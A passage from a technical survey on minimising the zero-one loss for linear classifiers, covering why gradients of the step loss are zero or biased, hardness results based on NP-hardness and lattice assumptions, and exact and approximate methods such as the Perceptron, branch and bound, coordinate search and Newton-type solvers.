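The zero-one risk also satisfies Goldstein stationarity trivially. Every gradient in every ball is zero, so every average of them is zero, and every point is stationary for every $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, even when the ball is wide enough to include much better classifiers. A more recent notion, $(\lambda, \varepsilon)$-stationarity, allows averages over gradients at any distance but adds a penalty proportional to $\lambda$ times the mean squared distance. Kornowski notes that it has been useful in analysing popular optimisers such as Adam. The zero-one risk satisfies this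 condition trivially too, because the gradient at the point itself is zero and has no distance penalty.

Research on Goldstein stationarity has moved quickly, but all of it keeps some form of continuity:

- Cutkosky and co-authors proved in 2023 that $1/(\delta\varepsilon^3)$ is the best possible rate, up to constants, when the gradients are noisy. Kornowski proved in 2026 that it is also the best possible when they are exact. For smooth functions, by contrast, exact gradients reduce the cost from $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$.
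- These rates do not depend on the dimension, but only randomised algorithms can achieve that, as *On the Complexity of Deterministic Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) showed. *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* (2026) puts the cost for algorithms that make no random choices at exponentially many queries.
- Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints*, study the cost when the parameters must stay inside a region such as a ball or a box. Their objective functions are still Lipschitz.
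- *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the requirement of a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space, but replaces it with a generalised Lipschitz condition.

Even for Lipschitz functions, the guarantee is modest, because a Goldstein stationary point need not be Clarke stationary. This is true even of convex functions. For example, $w = 0.05$ can be Goldstein stationary for $|w|$, but it is not Clarke stationary.

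### Stochastic gradients with the wrong average

The population risk $F$ can have a useful slope even where the empirical risk does not. For a Lipschitz loss, the gradient on a fresh random example equals the gradient of $F$ on average, so stochastic gradient descent with fresh examples descends $F$. For the zero-one loss, the average gradient does not generally equal the gradient of $F$.

Let the inputs be uniform on a circle around the origin, and let a weight vector $w^*$ determine the labels with no noise. Consider a halfspace whose weight vector $w$ makes an angle $\theta$ with $w^*$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and $\pi$. The two classifiers disagree exactly on the inputs that lie between their boundary lines. Those inputs form two opposite arcs, each of length $\theta$ radians, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. So

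$$F = \frac{2\theta}{2\pi} = \frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

The error rate is 50% at a right angle and 10% at 18 degrees. Its slope is $1/\pi \approx 0.318$ per radian at every angle strictly between 0 and $\pi$, so gradient descent on $F$ would rotate $w$ steadily towards $w^*$.

The same formula holds for inputs uniform on a sphere in any dimension. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on Langevin dynamics, use it to prove that $F$ is Lipschitz as long as $w$ stays away from the origin, and their result also covers noisy labels. $F$ still isn't smooth, because $\theta/\pi$ has a kink at $\theta = 0$, where the error is lowest.

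The loss on any single input, by contrast, is a step function of $\theta$, so its derivative is zero at almost every angle. At any $\theta$, the average of these derivatives over all inputs is zero. The true slope is $1/\pi$, so the bias is as large as the gradient.

A derivative is a limit of ratios, and the order of the limit and the average matters here. Rotate $w$ by a further small angle $h$ away from $w^*$. The loss changes only for inputs in two thin arcs of length $h$, which contain a fraction $h/\pi$ of all inputs. For those inputs the loss rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio of the change in loss to the change in angle is $1/h$. The average ratio is

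$$\frac{h}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{\pi}$$

for every small $h$, so its limit is $1/\pi$. But for any single input off the boundary, the ratio is exactly zero once $h$ is small enough. As $h$ shrinks, an ever smaller share of the inputs accounts for the whole average, with ever larger ratios, and in the limit no input is left to account for it.

The dominated convergence theorem is the usual justification for exchanging a limit and an average. It requires a single function of $x$, with a finite average, that is at least as large as the ratio for every $h$. An input at angular distance $s$ ahead of the moving boundary has a ratio of $1/h$ once $h$ reaches $s$, so the function must be at least $1/s$ there. The integral of $1/s$ near zero is infinite, so no such function exists. With a Lipschitz loss, the ratio never exceeds the Lipschitz constant, so that constant can serve as the function.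 *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) accordingly rules out differentiating inside the average to obtain gradients when the cost function is discontinuous.

### The missing boundary term

The missing slope comes from the boundary. Write $F$ as an integral over the region of mistakes,

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\cdot 2\int_0^\theta 1\, da.$$

The integrand is the constant 1, so its derivative is zero. By the Leibniz rule for integrals with variable limits, the integral's derivative comes entirely from the moving upper limit $\theta$.

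Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, prove a general formula for the gradient in statistical models that contain "if" statements. The true gradient is the average of the pointwise gradients plus an integral over the surfaces where the function switches formula. This integral can matter even though the surfaces have volume zero, and the paper gives an example where the true gradient differs from the average of the pointwise gradients at every parameter value.

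*Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs* (Lakshtanov, 2026) derives the correction for financial options. In its formula, each piece of boundary contributes the size of the jump, times the density of the random inputs there, times the speed at which the boundary moves as the parameter changes. On the circle, the jump is 1, the density is $1/(2\pi)$ per radian, the speed is 1, and there are two boundary points, which gives $1/\pi$.

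His experiments include an option that becomes worthless if a share price falls below 80. Near that barrier and close to expiry, automatic differentiation gives a sensitivity to the share price of 0.35, while the corrected value is 3.24. Pointwise gradients still recover part of the sensitivity because the option's payoff varies smoothly away from the barrier, but they recover none of it for the zero-one loss, which is constant on both sides of its jump.

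A partly correct gradient can be worse than none, because nothing signals the error. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives an example in which one tries to maximise the average of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + \mathbf{1}[s + \theta \ge 0]$$

over a standard Gaussian $s$. The average of the pointwise derivatives is $-\theta$, which vanishes at 0. The true derivative has an extra boundary term, the Gaussian density at $\theta$, and it vanishes at about 0.37. Gradient ascent with the biased estimate therefore converges to a point that isn't a maximum.

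Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, identifies this mistake in a 2025 paper on integer programming, which justified exchanging the derivative and the average by noting that its function was differentiable almost everywhere. Sornwanee's minimal counterexample is the function that equals $p$ when a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is below $p$, and 0 otherwise. Its average is $p^2$, with derivative $2p$, but the average of its derivatives is only $p$.

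Sornwanee also works out what the flawed algorithm does. With one variable, its updates amount to gradient descent on a different function from the intended one. That function is a better objective, which may explain the good results in the original paper. With two variables, the updates need not follow the gradient of any function.

### Why more data does not help

For the zero-one loss, the average of single-example gradients is zero, however many there are. Their variance is also zero, so comparing them does not reveal the bias.

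A large sample contains information about the slope of $F$ only over finite distances. Suppose there are 10,000 examples on the circle, and compare the empirical risk at $\theta$ and at $\theta + h$. With $h = 0.1$, the boundary crosses about 318 examples, and dividing the change in risk by $h$ estimates the slope as 0.318, with a typical error of about 0.018. With $h = 0.001$, it crosses about three, and the typical error grows to 0.18, more than half the slope. With $h$ at one millionth, it almost always crosses none, and the estimate is zero. The derivative of $f$ is the limit of these estimates as $h$ goes to zero, so it loses the sample's information about the slope.

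Lakshtanov can compute the boundary term and add it because he simulates share prices from a Gaussian distribution and so knows the density at the boundary. In classification the density of the inputs is unknown, and a finite sample almost never has a point exactly on the boundary, so one would have to estimate the term from examples near the boundary.

By contrast, the user chooses the density of noise added to the parameters, so this noise can restore a usable gradient. *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* (2025) proves convergence for some schemes of this type under a condition weak enough to allow bounded jumps.

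### ReLU networks

ReLU networks are also non-smooth and non-convex, yet they train well with ordinary gradient methods. Their success doesn't mean that the zero gradient of the zero-one loss can be ignored in practice. Both kinds of function are differentiable almost everywhere, so some other property must explain the difference.

A ReLU unit has a kink at its switching point but no jump. Its output is 0 on one side and rises from 0 on the other, so the jump in the boundary formula is zero and the boundary term vanishes. With a continuous training loss such as the logistic loss, and under mild conditions on the data, averaging the per-example gradients gives the correct gradient.

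*Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) makes this rigorous. Automatic differentiation is how software computes gradients, by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program. The chain rule has no clear meaning at a kink, and kinks do come up in practice. In the paper's experiments with small random networks, a ReLU unit received an input of exactly 0, where it has its kink, with substantial probability for some architectures.

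Their solution is to define an acceptable generalised gradient by what it must do along a path. A conservative field $D$ for $f$ assigns one or more vectors to each point so that, for any suitable path $\gamma$ from $a$ to $b$,

$$f(b) - f(a) = \int_0^1 \langle D(\gamma(t)), \dot\gamma(t)\rangle\, dt.$$

Automatic differentiation computes a conservative field when the program's building blocks are locally Lipschitz and have conservative fields themselves. If the building blocks also belong to a broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes nearly everything in common use, the field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere. Stochastic gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps then approaches the set of critical points with probability one, provided the parameters stay bounded.

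The zero-one risk of a halfspace or a ReLU network also belongs to that broad class, since a step function is simple enough to qualify. Only the Lipschitz condition fails. Automatic differentiation of the zero-one risk returns zero everywhere, and the zero field is conservative. But integrating that field recovers only constant functions, so gradient descent on the zero-one risk behaves as it would on a constant function.

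The theorem doesn't fully explain why ReLU networks train well, because it gives no convergence rate and a critical point may have a high loss. A ReLU unit can also get stuck, because its gradient is zero if its input is negative on every training example. But the other units usually still have useful gradients, so the loss keeps falling. If the training objective is the zero-one loss, however, every weight has a zero gradient.

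## How hard exact minimisation is, and which methods attempt it

Gradient methods fail when the gradient is zero, but other algorithms may still find the minimum easily. With $n$ examples on a line, as in the five-point example, one can sort the inputs and sweep the threshold from left to right, updating the count of mistakes at each input. That takes about $n \log n$ steps, even with noisy labels. A function can also have a gradient everywhere and still be hard to minimise. Replacing the jumps in the zero-one risk with sigmoids gives it a gradient, but an algorithm that could always find the global minimum of the smoothed function, however steep the sigmoids, could also find the fewest mistakes.

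### Separable data

Suppose that some halfspace labels every training example correctly. The risk is as flat as ever, but finding a $w$ with no mistakes is easy. Multiplying a correct $w$ by a large enough number makes every margin at least 1, so it is enough to solve the inequalities

$$y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle \ge 1 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

They are linear in $w$, so this is a linear program, which takes polynomial time.

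The Perceptron also reaches zero mistakes, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that gives every example a margin of at least $\gamma > 0$, and let $R$ be the length of the longest input. The algorithm starts at $w = 0$, and each update adds $y_ix_i$ for an example $i$ that $w$ gets wrong. This raises $\langle w, u\rangle$ by $y_i\langle x_i, u\rangle \ge \gamma$, so after $k$ updates $\langle w, u\rangle \ge k\gamma$. Meanwhile $w$ grows slowly, because

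$$\|w + y_ix_i\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle + \|x_i\|^2 \le \|w\|^2 + R^2.$$

The middle term is never positive, since the algorithm updates only on mistakes. After $k$ updates, the length of $w$ is therefore at most $R\sqrt{k}$. An inner product with a vector of length 1 cannot exceed the length of the other vector, so $k\gamma \le R\sqrt{k}$, which gives

$$k \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

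This is the bound from the first section, with $\gamma = 1/B$. It does not depend on the number of examples or the dimension. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the Perceptron makes at most 100 updates, whether there are ten examples or ten million. With $\gamma = 10^{-6}$, the bound is a trillion updates, and a linear program is the better choice.

The proof requires $u$ to classify every example correctly. If one example is mislabelled, each update on it can lower $\langle w, u\rangle$, and then the first inequality fails.

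### The fewest mistakes on noisy data

Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that finding the halfspace with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard when no halfspace classifies every training example correctly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

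The usual way to prove such a result is to encode a problem already known to be NP-hard. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, use the clique problem. A clique in a graph is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, and finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard. Here is a simplified version of their construction for a graph with $n$ vertices. The weights are $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_n$, one for each vertex and one extra. Every example has the label +1, so labelling it correctly means giving it a positive score. There are three groups of examples, which ask for the following:

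- $w_0 > 0$;
- $1.1\,w_0 - w_i - w_j > 0$, for each pair of vertices $i, j$ without an edge;
- $w_i - 0.9\,w_0 > 0$, for each vertex $i$.

The data set contains $n + 1$ copies of each example in the first two groups and one copy of each in the third. Setting $w_0 = 1$ and all other weights to 0 classifies the first two groups correctly and makes $n$ mistakes. Misclassifying any example in the first two groups adds $n + 1$ mistakes, so the best halfspace classifies them all correctly. If it also labels vertices $i$ and $j$ correctly, then $w_i + w_j > 1.8\,w_0$, which is possible only if an edge joins them. The vertices it labels correctly therefore form a clique.

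In the other direction, any clique gives a halfspace with $w_0 = 1$, $w_i = 1$ for the vertices in the clique and $w_i = 0$ for the rest. A pair without an edge has at most one member in the clique, so its weights sum to at most 1, and the only mistakes are the vertices outside the clique. The minimum number of mistakes is therefore $n$ minus the size of the largest clique. An algorithm that minimised the zero-one risk in polynomial time would also solve the clique problem in polynomial time.

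This reduction proves only that exact minimisation is hard. A graph with 100 vertices and half of all possible edges gives about 250,000 examples, and whether its largest clique has 9 or 10 vertices changes the minimum number of mistakes by one. In practice an error rate within a percentage point of the best would be good enough.

Two 2006 papers, one by Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami and the other by Guruswami and Raghavendra, showed that even a very crude approximation is NP-hard. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, even if some halfspace labels a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that labels a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this means that finding a 51% solution is hard even when a 99% solution exists. Getting half right is easy, because either a halfspace or its opposite labels at least half of the examples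 correctly (if no score is zero). Guruswami and Raghavendra's proof works even when every feature is binary.

These theorems concern adversarial label noise. If the 1% of wrong labels came from Massart noise instead, the 2019 algorithm described in the first section would get close to 1% error.

### Proper and improper learning

A proper learner for halfspaces must return a halfspace, while an improper learner may return any classifier whose error is close to that of the best halfspace. The 2019 algorithm for Massart noise is improper because it returns a list of halfspaces to be applied in turn.

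The NP-hardness proofs above apply only to proper learners, because the proofs recover a clique from the weights, which a general classifier doesn't have. Counting training mistakes is also pointless for an improper learner, which could memorise the sample and make none. Hardness results for improper learning therefore concern the population risk, and they rest on cryptographic assumptions.

The main hardness assumption concerns Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced. Someone picks a secret vector $s$ of $d$ whole numbers between 0 and $q - 1$ and publishes many pairs, each consisting of a random vector $x$ and the number $\langle s, x\rangle$ plus a little noise, reduced modulo $q$. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which the second number is completely random. Linear algebra would find $s$ if there were no noise, but with noise no known algorithm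 comes near polynomial time for the settings that cryptographers use. Regev also proved that LWE is at least as hard as approximate versions of the problem of finding short vectors in an arbitrary lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). These approximate problems are not known to be NP-hard, so assuming that they are hard is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

Tiegel (2023), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, uses a continuous version of LWE. Each sample pairs a Gaussian input with a number, which is the input's position along a hidden direction, multiplied by a constant and reduced modulo 1, plus noise. Tiegel labels an input +1 if its number is close to 0 and −1 if it is close to 1/2, and discards the rest. The positive inputs lie in thin parallel slabs perpendicular to the hidden direction, and the negative inputs lie in slabs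 halfway between them.

Someone who knows the direction can label almost every input correctly with a polynomial that changes sign between neighbouring slabs. Without the direction, no efficient test can distinguish the data from Gaussian inputs with coin-toss labels, if the lattice assumption holds. An efficient learner that predicted the labels noticeably better than chance would provide such a test, because no learner can do that for coin tosses.

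The good classifier here is a polynomial, which is a halfspace over more features. For example, a quadratic in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is linear in the six features $1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2, x_2^2$. Tiegel concludes that with $M$ features no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, can achieve error more than negligibly below one half, even if opt tends to zero as $M$ grows. The number of original inputs is only slightly larger than $\log M$, so the proof has to assume that the lattice problems are hard even for algorithms that take somewhat less than exponential time.

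The theorem requires that Opt not be too small. If Opt is about $(\log M)/M$, a sample of a few times $M$ examples has no wrong labels with probability about one over a power of $M$. An algorithm can then find a good halfspace by drawing polynomially many such samples, running a linear program on each and testing the results on fresh data.

### Gaussian inputs

The problem becomes easier if we assume something about the inputs, most commonly that they are standard Gaussian, while leaving the labels arbitrary. Under the Gaussian assumption, an improper algorithm from 2008 by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio reaches opt $+\ \varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $d$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

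*Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) builds on this algorithm and explains its logic. The algorithm fits a low-degree polynomial $P$ to the labels by minimising the average of $|P(x) - y|$. Some such polynomial is within $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace's output, on average. The best halfspace misclassifies a fraction opt of the inputs, and its output differs from the label by 2 on each of them, so the minimum is at most $2\,\text{opt} + \varepsilon$. To classify, the algorithm chooses a threshold at random between −1 and 1 and predicts +1 when $P(x)$ is above it. If the label is +1 and $P(x) = 0.4$, the prediction is wrong with probability 0.3, which is half the distance between 0.4 and 1. The expected error is therefore at most half the average distance, which is at most $\text{opt} + \varepsilon/2$.

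The computation is large because the polynomial's degree must be of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the degree is 100, ignoring constants, and a polynomial of degree 100 in 1,000 variables has about $10^{144}$ coefficients.

For proper learning, the fastest algorithm comes from Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*. It also starts by fitting a polynomial, but only to find out which directions matter. The steps are:

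1. Fit a polynomial $P$ of degree about $1/\varepsilon^2$ by minimising the logistic loss plus two penalties, one of which discourages $P$ from varying in many directions.
2. Average the matrix $\nabla P(x)\nabla P(x)^T$ over the inputs, and keep the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. These are the directions along which $P$ varies most.
3. List halfspaces whose weight vectors lie in the span of those directions, spaced finely enough to be within $\varepsilon$ of any other.
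4. Return the one with the fewest mistakes on a fresh sample.

The last step minimises the zero-one loss directly, which is feasible because the number of directions kept doesn't grow with $d$. The previous proper algorithm used the squared loss in the first step, which requires a degree of about $1/\varepsilon^4$. Tikhonov and Vasilyan's method also extends to any yes-or-no combination of $K$ halfspaces. The only earlier proper algorithm for these combinations was a search that takes time exponential in $d$.

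| Learner for Gaussian inputs | Returns | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | sign of a polynomial | opt $+\ \varepsilon$ | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Earlier proper learner (2021) | halfspace | opt $+\ \varepsilon$ | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^4)} + (1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon^6)}$ |
| Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026) | halfspace | opt $+\ \varepsilon$ | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)} + (1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon^{2.5})}$ |
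| Constant-factor learner (2022) | halfspace | $C\cdot$opt $+\ \varepsilon$ | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |

Only the constant-factor learner is fast for small $\varepsilon$. When $C$ is 5, it guarantees about 5% error if opt is 1%, but nothing if opt is 30%.

The exponent $1/\varepsilon^2$ is probably close to the best possible. Tiegel shows that, under the same lattice assumption, reaching opt $+\ \varepsilon$ takes time at least about $d^{1/\varepsilon^{2-\beta}}$ for every $\beta > 0$, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, a lower bound of $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ holds without any assumption.

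Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren showed in 2023 that if LWE is hard, no polynomial-time learner reaches opt $+\ 1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ for any $c > 0$. Their proof used two parallel halfspaces, at least one of which doesn't pass through the origin, so it left open whether homogeneous halfspaces are easier to learn. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves the same bound for homogeneous halfspaces.

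In this construction, the labels alternate in stripes along the hidden direction. Suppose the first stripe on the positive side of the origin is labelled +1, the next −1, and so on, with the signs reversed on the negative side. Gaussian density falls with distance from the origin, so on the positive side each +1 stripe has slightly more probability than the −1 stripe after it. The homogeneous halfspace along the hidden direction is therefore correct slightly more than half the time, or about 52% for noiseless stripes of width 0.1. A learner that always came within one percentage point of the best halfspace would beat chance on such data but not on coin-toss labels. It could therefore tell the two apart, which would solve LWE.

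A gap remains between these bounds and the known algorithms. These algorithms reach opt $+\ \varepsilon$ in polynomial time for any constant $\varepsilon$, but need time of about $d^{\log d}$ to reach $\varepsilon \approx 1/\sqrt{\log d}$.

### Margins and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another way to make the problem easier is to compare the learner with a halfspace that has a margin. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and let $\text{opt}_\gamma$ be the smallest fraction of examples that a weight vector of length at most 1 can leave with margin $\gamma$ or less. If $\text{opt}_\gamma = 0$, the Perceptron needs at most $1/\gamma^2$ updates. With noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a proper learner whose error is at most $1.01\,\text{opt}_\gamma + \varepsilon$, in time polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ multiplied by about $2^{1/\gamma^2}$. For $\gamma = 0.1$, that last factor is roughly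 $2^{100}$, compared with the Perceptron's bound of 100 updates in the noiseless case.

Their algorithm corrects its weight vector in stages. If the current $w$ makes too many mistakes, the difference between $w$ and the best vector $w^*$ has a large component along the few directions in which the misclassified inputs are most spread out. The algorithm guesses the correction by trying every point on a fine grid in those directions, and a correct guess brings $w$ closer to $w^*$. The stages use about $1/\gamma^2$ directions in total, so the number of guesses is exponential in $1/\gamma^2$.

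Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), they also proved that this exponent is nearly optimal for proper learners with any constant factor in place of 1.01. ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three variables or their negations.

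ETH is false. An OpenAI model found an algorithm in October 2026 that solves 3-SAT in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a long-running theory blog, explains. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation that an internal Claude model found. Both have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

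The lower bound for learning with a margin can thus no longer be justified by its stated hypothesis, but a weaker one is enough to prove it. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether all of a set of constraints on pairs of variables can hold at once, or only a small fraction of them can. It converts an instance of size $n$ into a data set with margin about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A learner with running time $2^{(1/\gamma)^{2-\zeta}}$, for some fixed $\zeta > 0$, would then solve the constraint problem in time about $2^{n^{1-\zeta/2}}$. The weaker hypothesis, that no algorithm solves this problem in time $2^{n^{1-c}}$ for any fixed $c > 0$, therefore rules out such a learner.

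The new 3-SAT algorithm does not contradict that assumption, because it divides the exponent $n$ by roughly $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, which grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 1.4 for a million variables. The weaker hypothesis may well be true, but it has had far less scrutiny than ETH, which turned out to be false.

Two other results in the same paper do not assume ETH. The first assumes that no algorithm decides whether a graph has a clique of size $k$ in time $g(k)$ times a polynomial in the size of the graph, for any function $g$. Under this assumption, no proper learner reaches $\text{opt}_\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a factor of exactly 1, in time $h(1/\gamma)$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, for any function $h$. ETH implies this assumption, so the refutation of ETH removes an important argument for the assumption but does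 not disprove it. The second result assumes only that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems, and shows that no proper learner achieves a constant factor in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\gamma$. The Perceptron achieves a factor of $1/\gamma$ in polynomial time.

The new algorithm does not affect the NP-hardness theorems, because it is far from polynomial. According to Computational Complexity, it also gives nothing new for problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

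In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, puts its running time at about $n^{\log n}$ for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes cryptography more efficient. The hardness results for halfspaces rely on plain LWE and unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic reported no faster attack, quantum or classical. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

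CIRG also mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH and run in slightly less than exponential time. A similar attack on plain LWE would probably not undermine Huang and Juba's theorem, which assumes only that no algorithm solves LWE in time $2^{d^{1-c}}$ for a fixed $c > 0$.

### Listing every candidate

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the dimension grows. When the number of features $D$ is small and fixed, a complete search of the roughly $n^D$ labellings in Cover's list finds the fewest mistakes in polynomial time. If the inputs are in general position, the search can take every set of $D$ training inputs, draw the one boundary that passes through them and count the mistakes on the other inputs, trying both ways of assigning the labels to the two sides. This finds the minimum because the best boundary can be moved until it touches $D$ inputs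 without passing over any others, and a tiny shift then puts each of those $D$ inputs on its correct side.

In the five-point example, $D = 1$. A boundary through the input 2 classifies 1, 4 and 5 correctly and 3 incorrectly, and no other choice gives fewer than this one mistake.

With 1,000 examples and 3 features, there are about 166 million sets of three inputs, and checking each set takes about 1,000 scores. A processor that computes a billion scores a second would finish in about three minutes. With 10 features, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten, and the same processor would need about $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ seconds, or eight billion years.

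He and Little's 2023 algorithm is a more refined search of this type. It builds up the labellings one example at a time and drops any partial labelling that already has more mistakes than the best complete one found so far. This is safe because adding examples never reduces the number of mistakes. The algorithm returns a certified global minimum of the empirical risk.

### Integer programming and branch and bound

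An integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To count mistakes, give each example a variable $z_i$ that is 0 or 1, and minimise $z_1 + \dots + z_n$ subject to

$$y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle \ge 1 - Kz_i.$$

If $z_i = 0$, the example must have a margin of at least 1. If $z_i = 1$ and the constant $K$ is large enough, the inequality no longer restricts $w$, and the example counts as a mistake.

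Branch and bound solves such a program by letting each $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, whose minimum is a lower bound on the number of mistakes. The method picks an example and splits the problem into one case with $z_i = 0$ and another with $z_i = 1$. It computes a lower bound for each, and abandons any case whose bound is at least the number of mistakes made by the best halfspace found so far. When no cases remain, that halfspace is optimal. If the user stops the search early, the remaining lower bounds still limit how many more mistakes the best halfspace found can make than an optimal one.

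The method's weakness is its loose initial bounds. Setting $w = 0$ and every $z_i = 1/K$ satisfies all the inequalities, so the first lower bound is at most $n/K$. With 10,000 examples and $K = 100$, it can't exceed 100 mistakes, or 1% error, even if the best halfspace makes 3,000. The search may have to fix many of the $z_i$ before the bounds become useful.

Commercial solvers and better formulations have helped, but Zhou and colleagues still describe speed as the bottleneck. They left integer programming out of their experiments because it is very slow on medium and large data sets. Nguyen and Sanner, who tested branch and bound alongside approximate searches in 2013, found that minimising the zero-one loss directly was at least comparable in accuracy to logistic regression and support vector machines, and clearly better when the data contained outliers. (A support vector machine minimises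 the hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of $w$.)

### Coordinate search

Coordinate search changes one weight at a time. With the other weights fixed, the risk is a step function of that weight with at most $n$ jumps, so sorting the jumps gives the weight's best value in about $n\log n$ steps. Unlike gradient descent, this method can cross plateaus, because it compares the risk at distant points.

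The search stops when no change to a single weight lowers the risk, which does not guarantee a global minimum. In the five-point example with the score $wx + b$, suppose the search starts at $w = -1$ and $b = 2.5$, where the risk is 0.6. Changing $w$ alone can lower the risk to 0.4, and every $w$ above −0.5 does so by predicting + for all five inputs. The result depends on how the search breaks this tie. If it chooses $w = -0.4$, it gets stuck, because no change to $w$ or $b$ alone lowers the risk further. If it chooses $w = 1$, changing $b$ to −1.5 then reaches the global minimum of 0.2. Random restarts and random orderings improve the odds of finding the global minimum, but the method provides no lower bound to compare its result with.

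### Newton-type methods

Newton's method solves smooth equations by repeatedly replacing them with linear ones. To apply it to a step function, Zhou and colleagues minimise the squared length of $w$ plus a constant $\lambda$ times the number of examples with a margin below 1. That number includes correct predictions with small margins, so it isn't quite the zero-one risk. The squared length gives the objective a slope where the number of such examples is constant.

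Their equations come from the proximal operator of the step function, which finds the best compromise between lowering the loss and staying near the current point. If an example's margin is slightly below 1, the operator moves it to exactly 1. If the margin is far below 1, the penalty for moving it exceeds the reduction in loss, so the operator leaves it unchanged. Each iteration uses this rule to select a set of examples, requires their margins to be 1 (approximately, with a smoothing term), and solves a linear system for the new $w$.

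If the method starts close enough to a suitable solution, the error at each step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error, so it converges very fast. But convergence is not guaranteed from a distant start, and the solution is only a local minimum. The standard way to extend the guarantee to distant starts needs a function that measures progress, and the authors know of none for this problem. Some settings of $\lambda$ and the step parameter also make $w = 0$ a solution of the equations.

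The method is fast in practice. On a laptop, it processed the Higgs data set, with 11 million examples and 28 features, in 5.6 seconds, while two standard linear solvers took 66 and 81 seconds. It classified 65.1% of the examples correctly, against 64.1% for both solvers. Across 40 data sets, it usually matched or slightly beat the five solvers in the comparison. These accuracies were measured on the training data, so they show that the method finds good minima, but not that its classifiers predict better on new data.

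*Newton Method for Soft Quadratic Surface Support Vector Machine* (Li and Song, 2026) extends the approach to curved boundaries, where the score is a quadratic function of the input. The paper's proof of fast convergence also requires starting near a solution. The table gives the method's average accuracy on held-out examples and average time when 80% of the data went to training.

| Data set | Newton, step loss | Quadratic boundary, hinge loss | Support vector machine |
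|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 98.3%, 0.008 s | 93.7%, 0.003 s | 95.0%, 0.003 s |
| Balance scale | 98.1%, 0.15 s | 94.2%, 0.004 s | 97.9%, 0.01 s |
| Online shoppers | 88.6%, 3.3 s | 78.2%, 8.0 s | 84.6%, 91 s |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 97.3%, 0.7 s | 97.5%, 4.5 s | 97.9%, 123 s |
| Skin colour | 95.9%, 3.7 s | no result | 99.9%, 180 s |

The Newton method is the most accurate on three of the five data sets and much faster than the support vector machine on the three largest. On the skin data its error rate is about 4%, compared with 0.1% for the support vector machine, probably because a quadratic boundary does not fit those data well. If so, even exactly minimising the zero-one loss over quadratic boundaries would not close the gap.

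## Convex surrogate losses and when they find the best classifier

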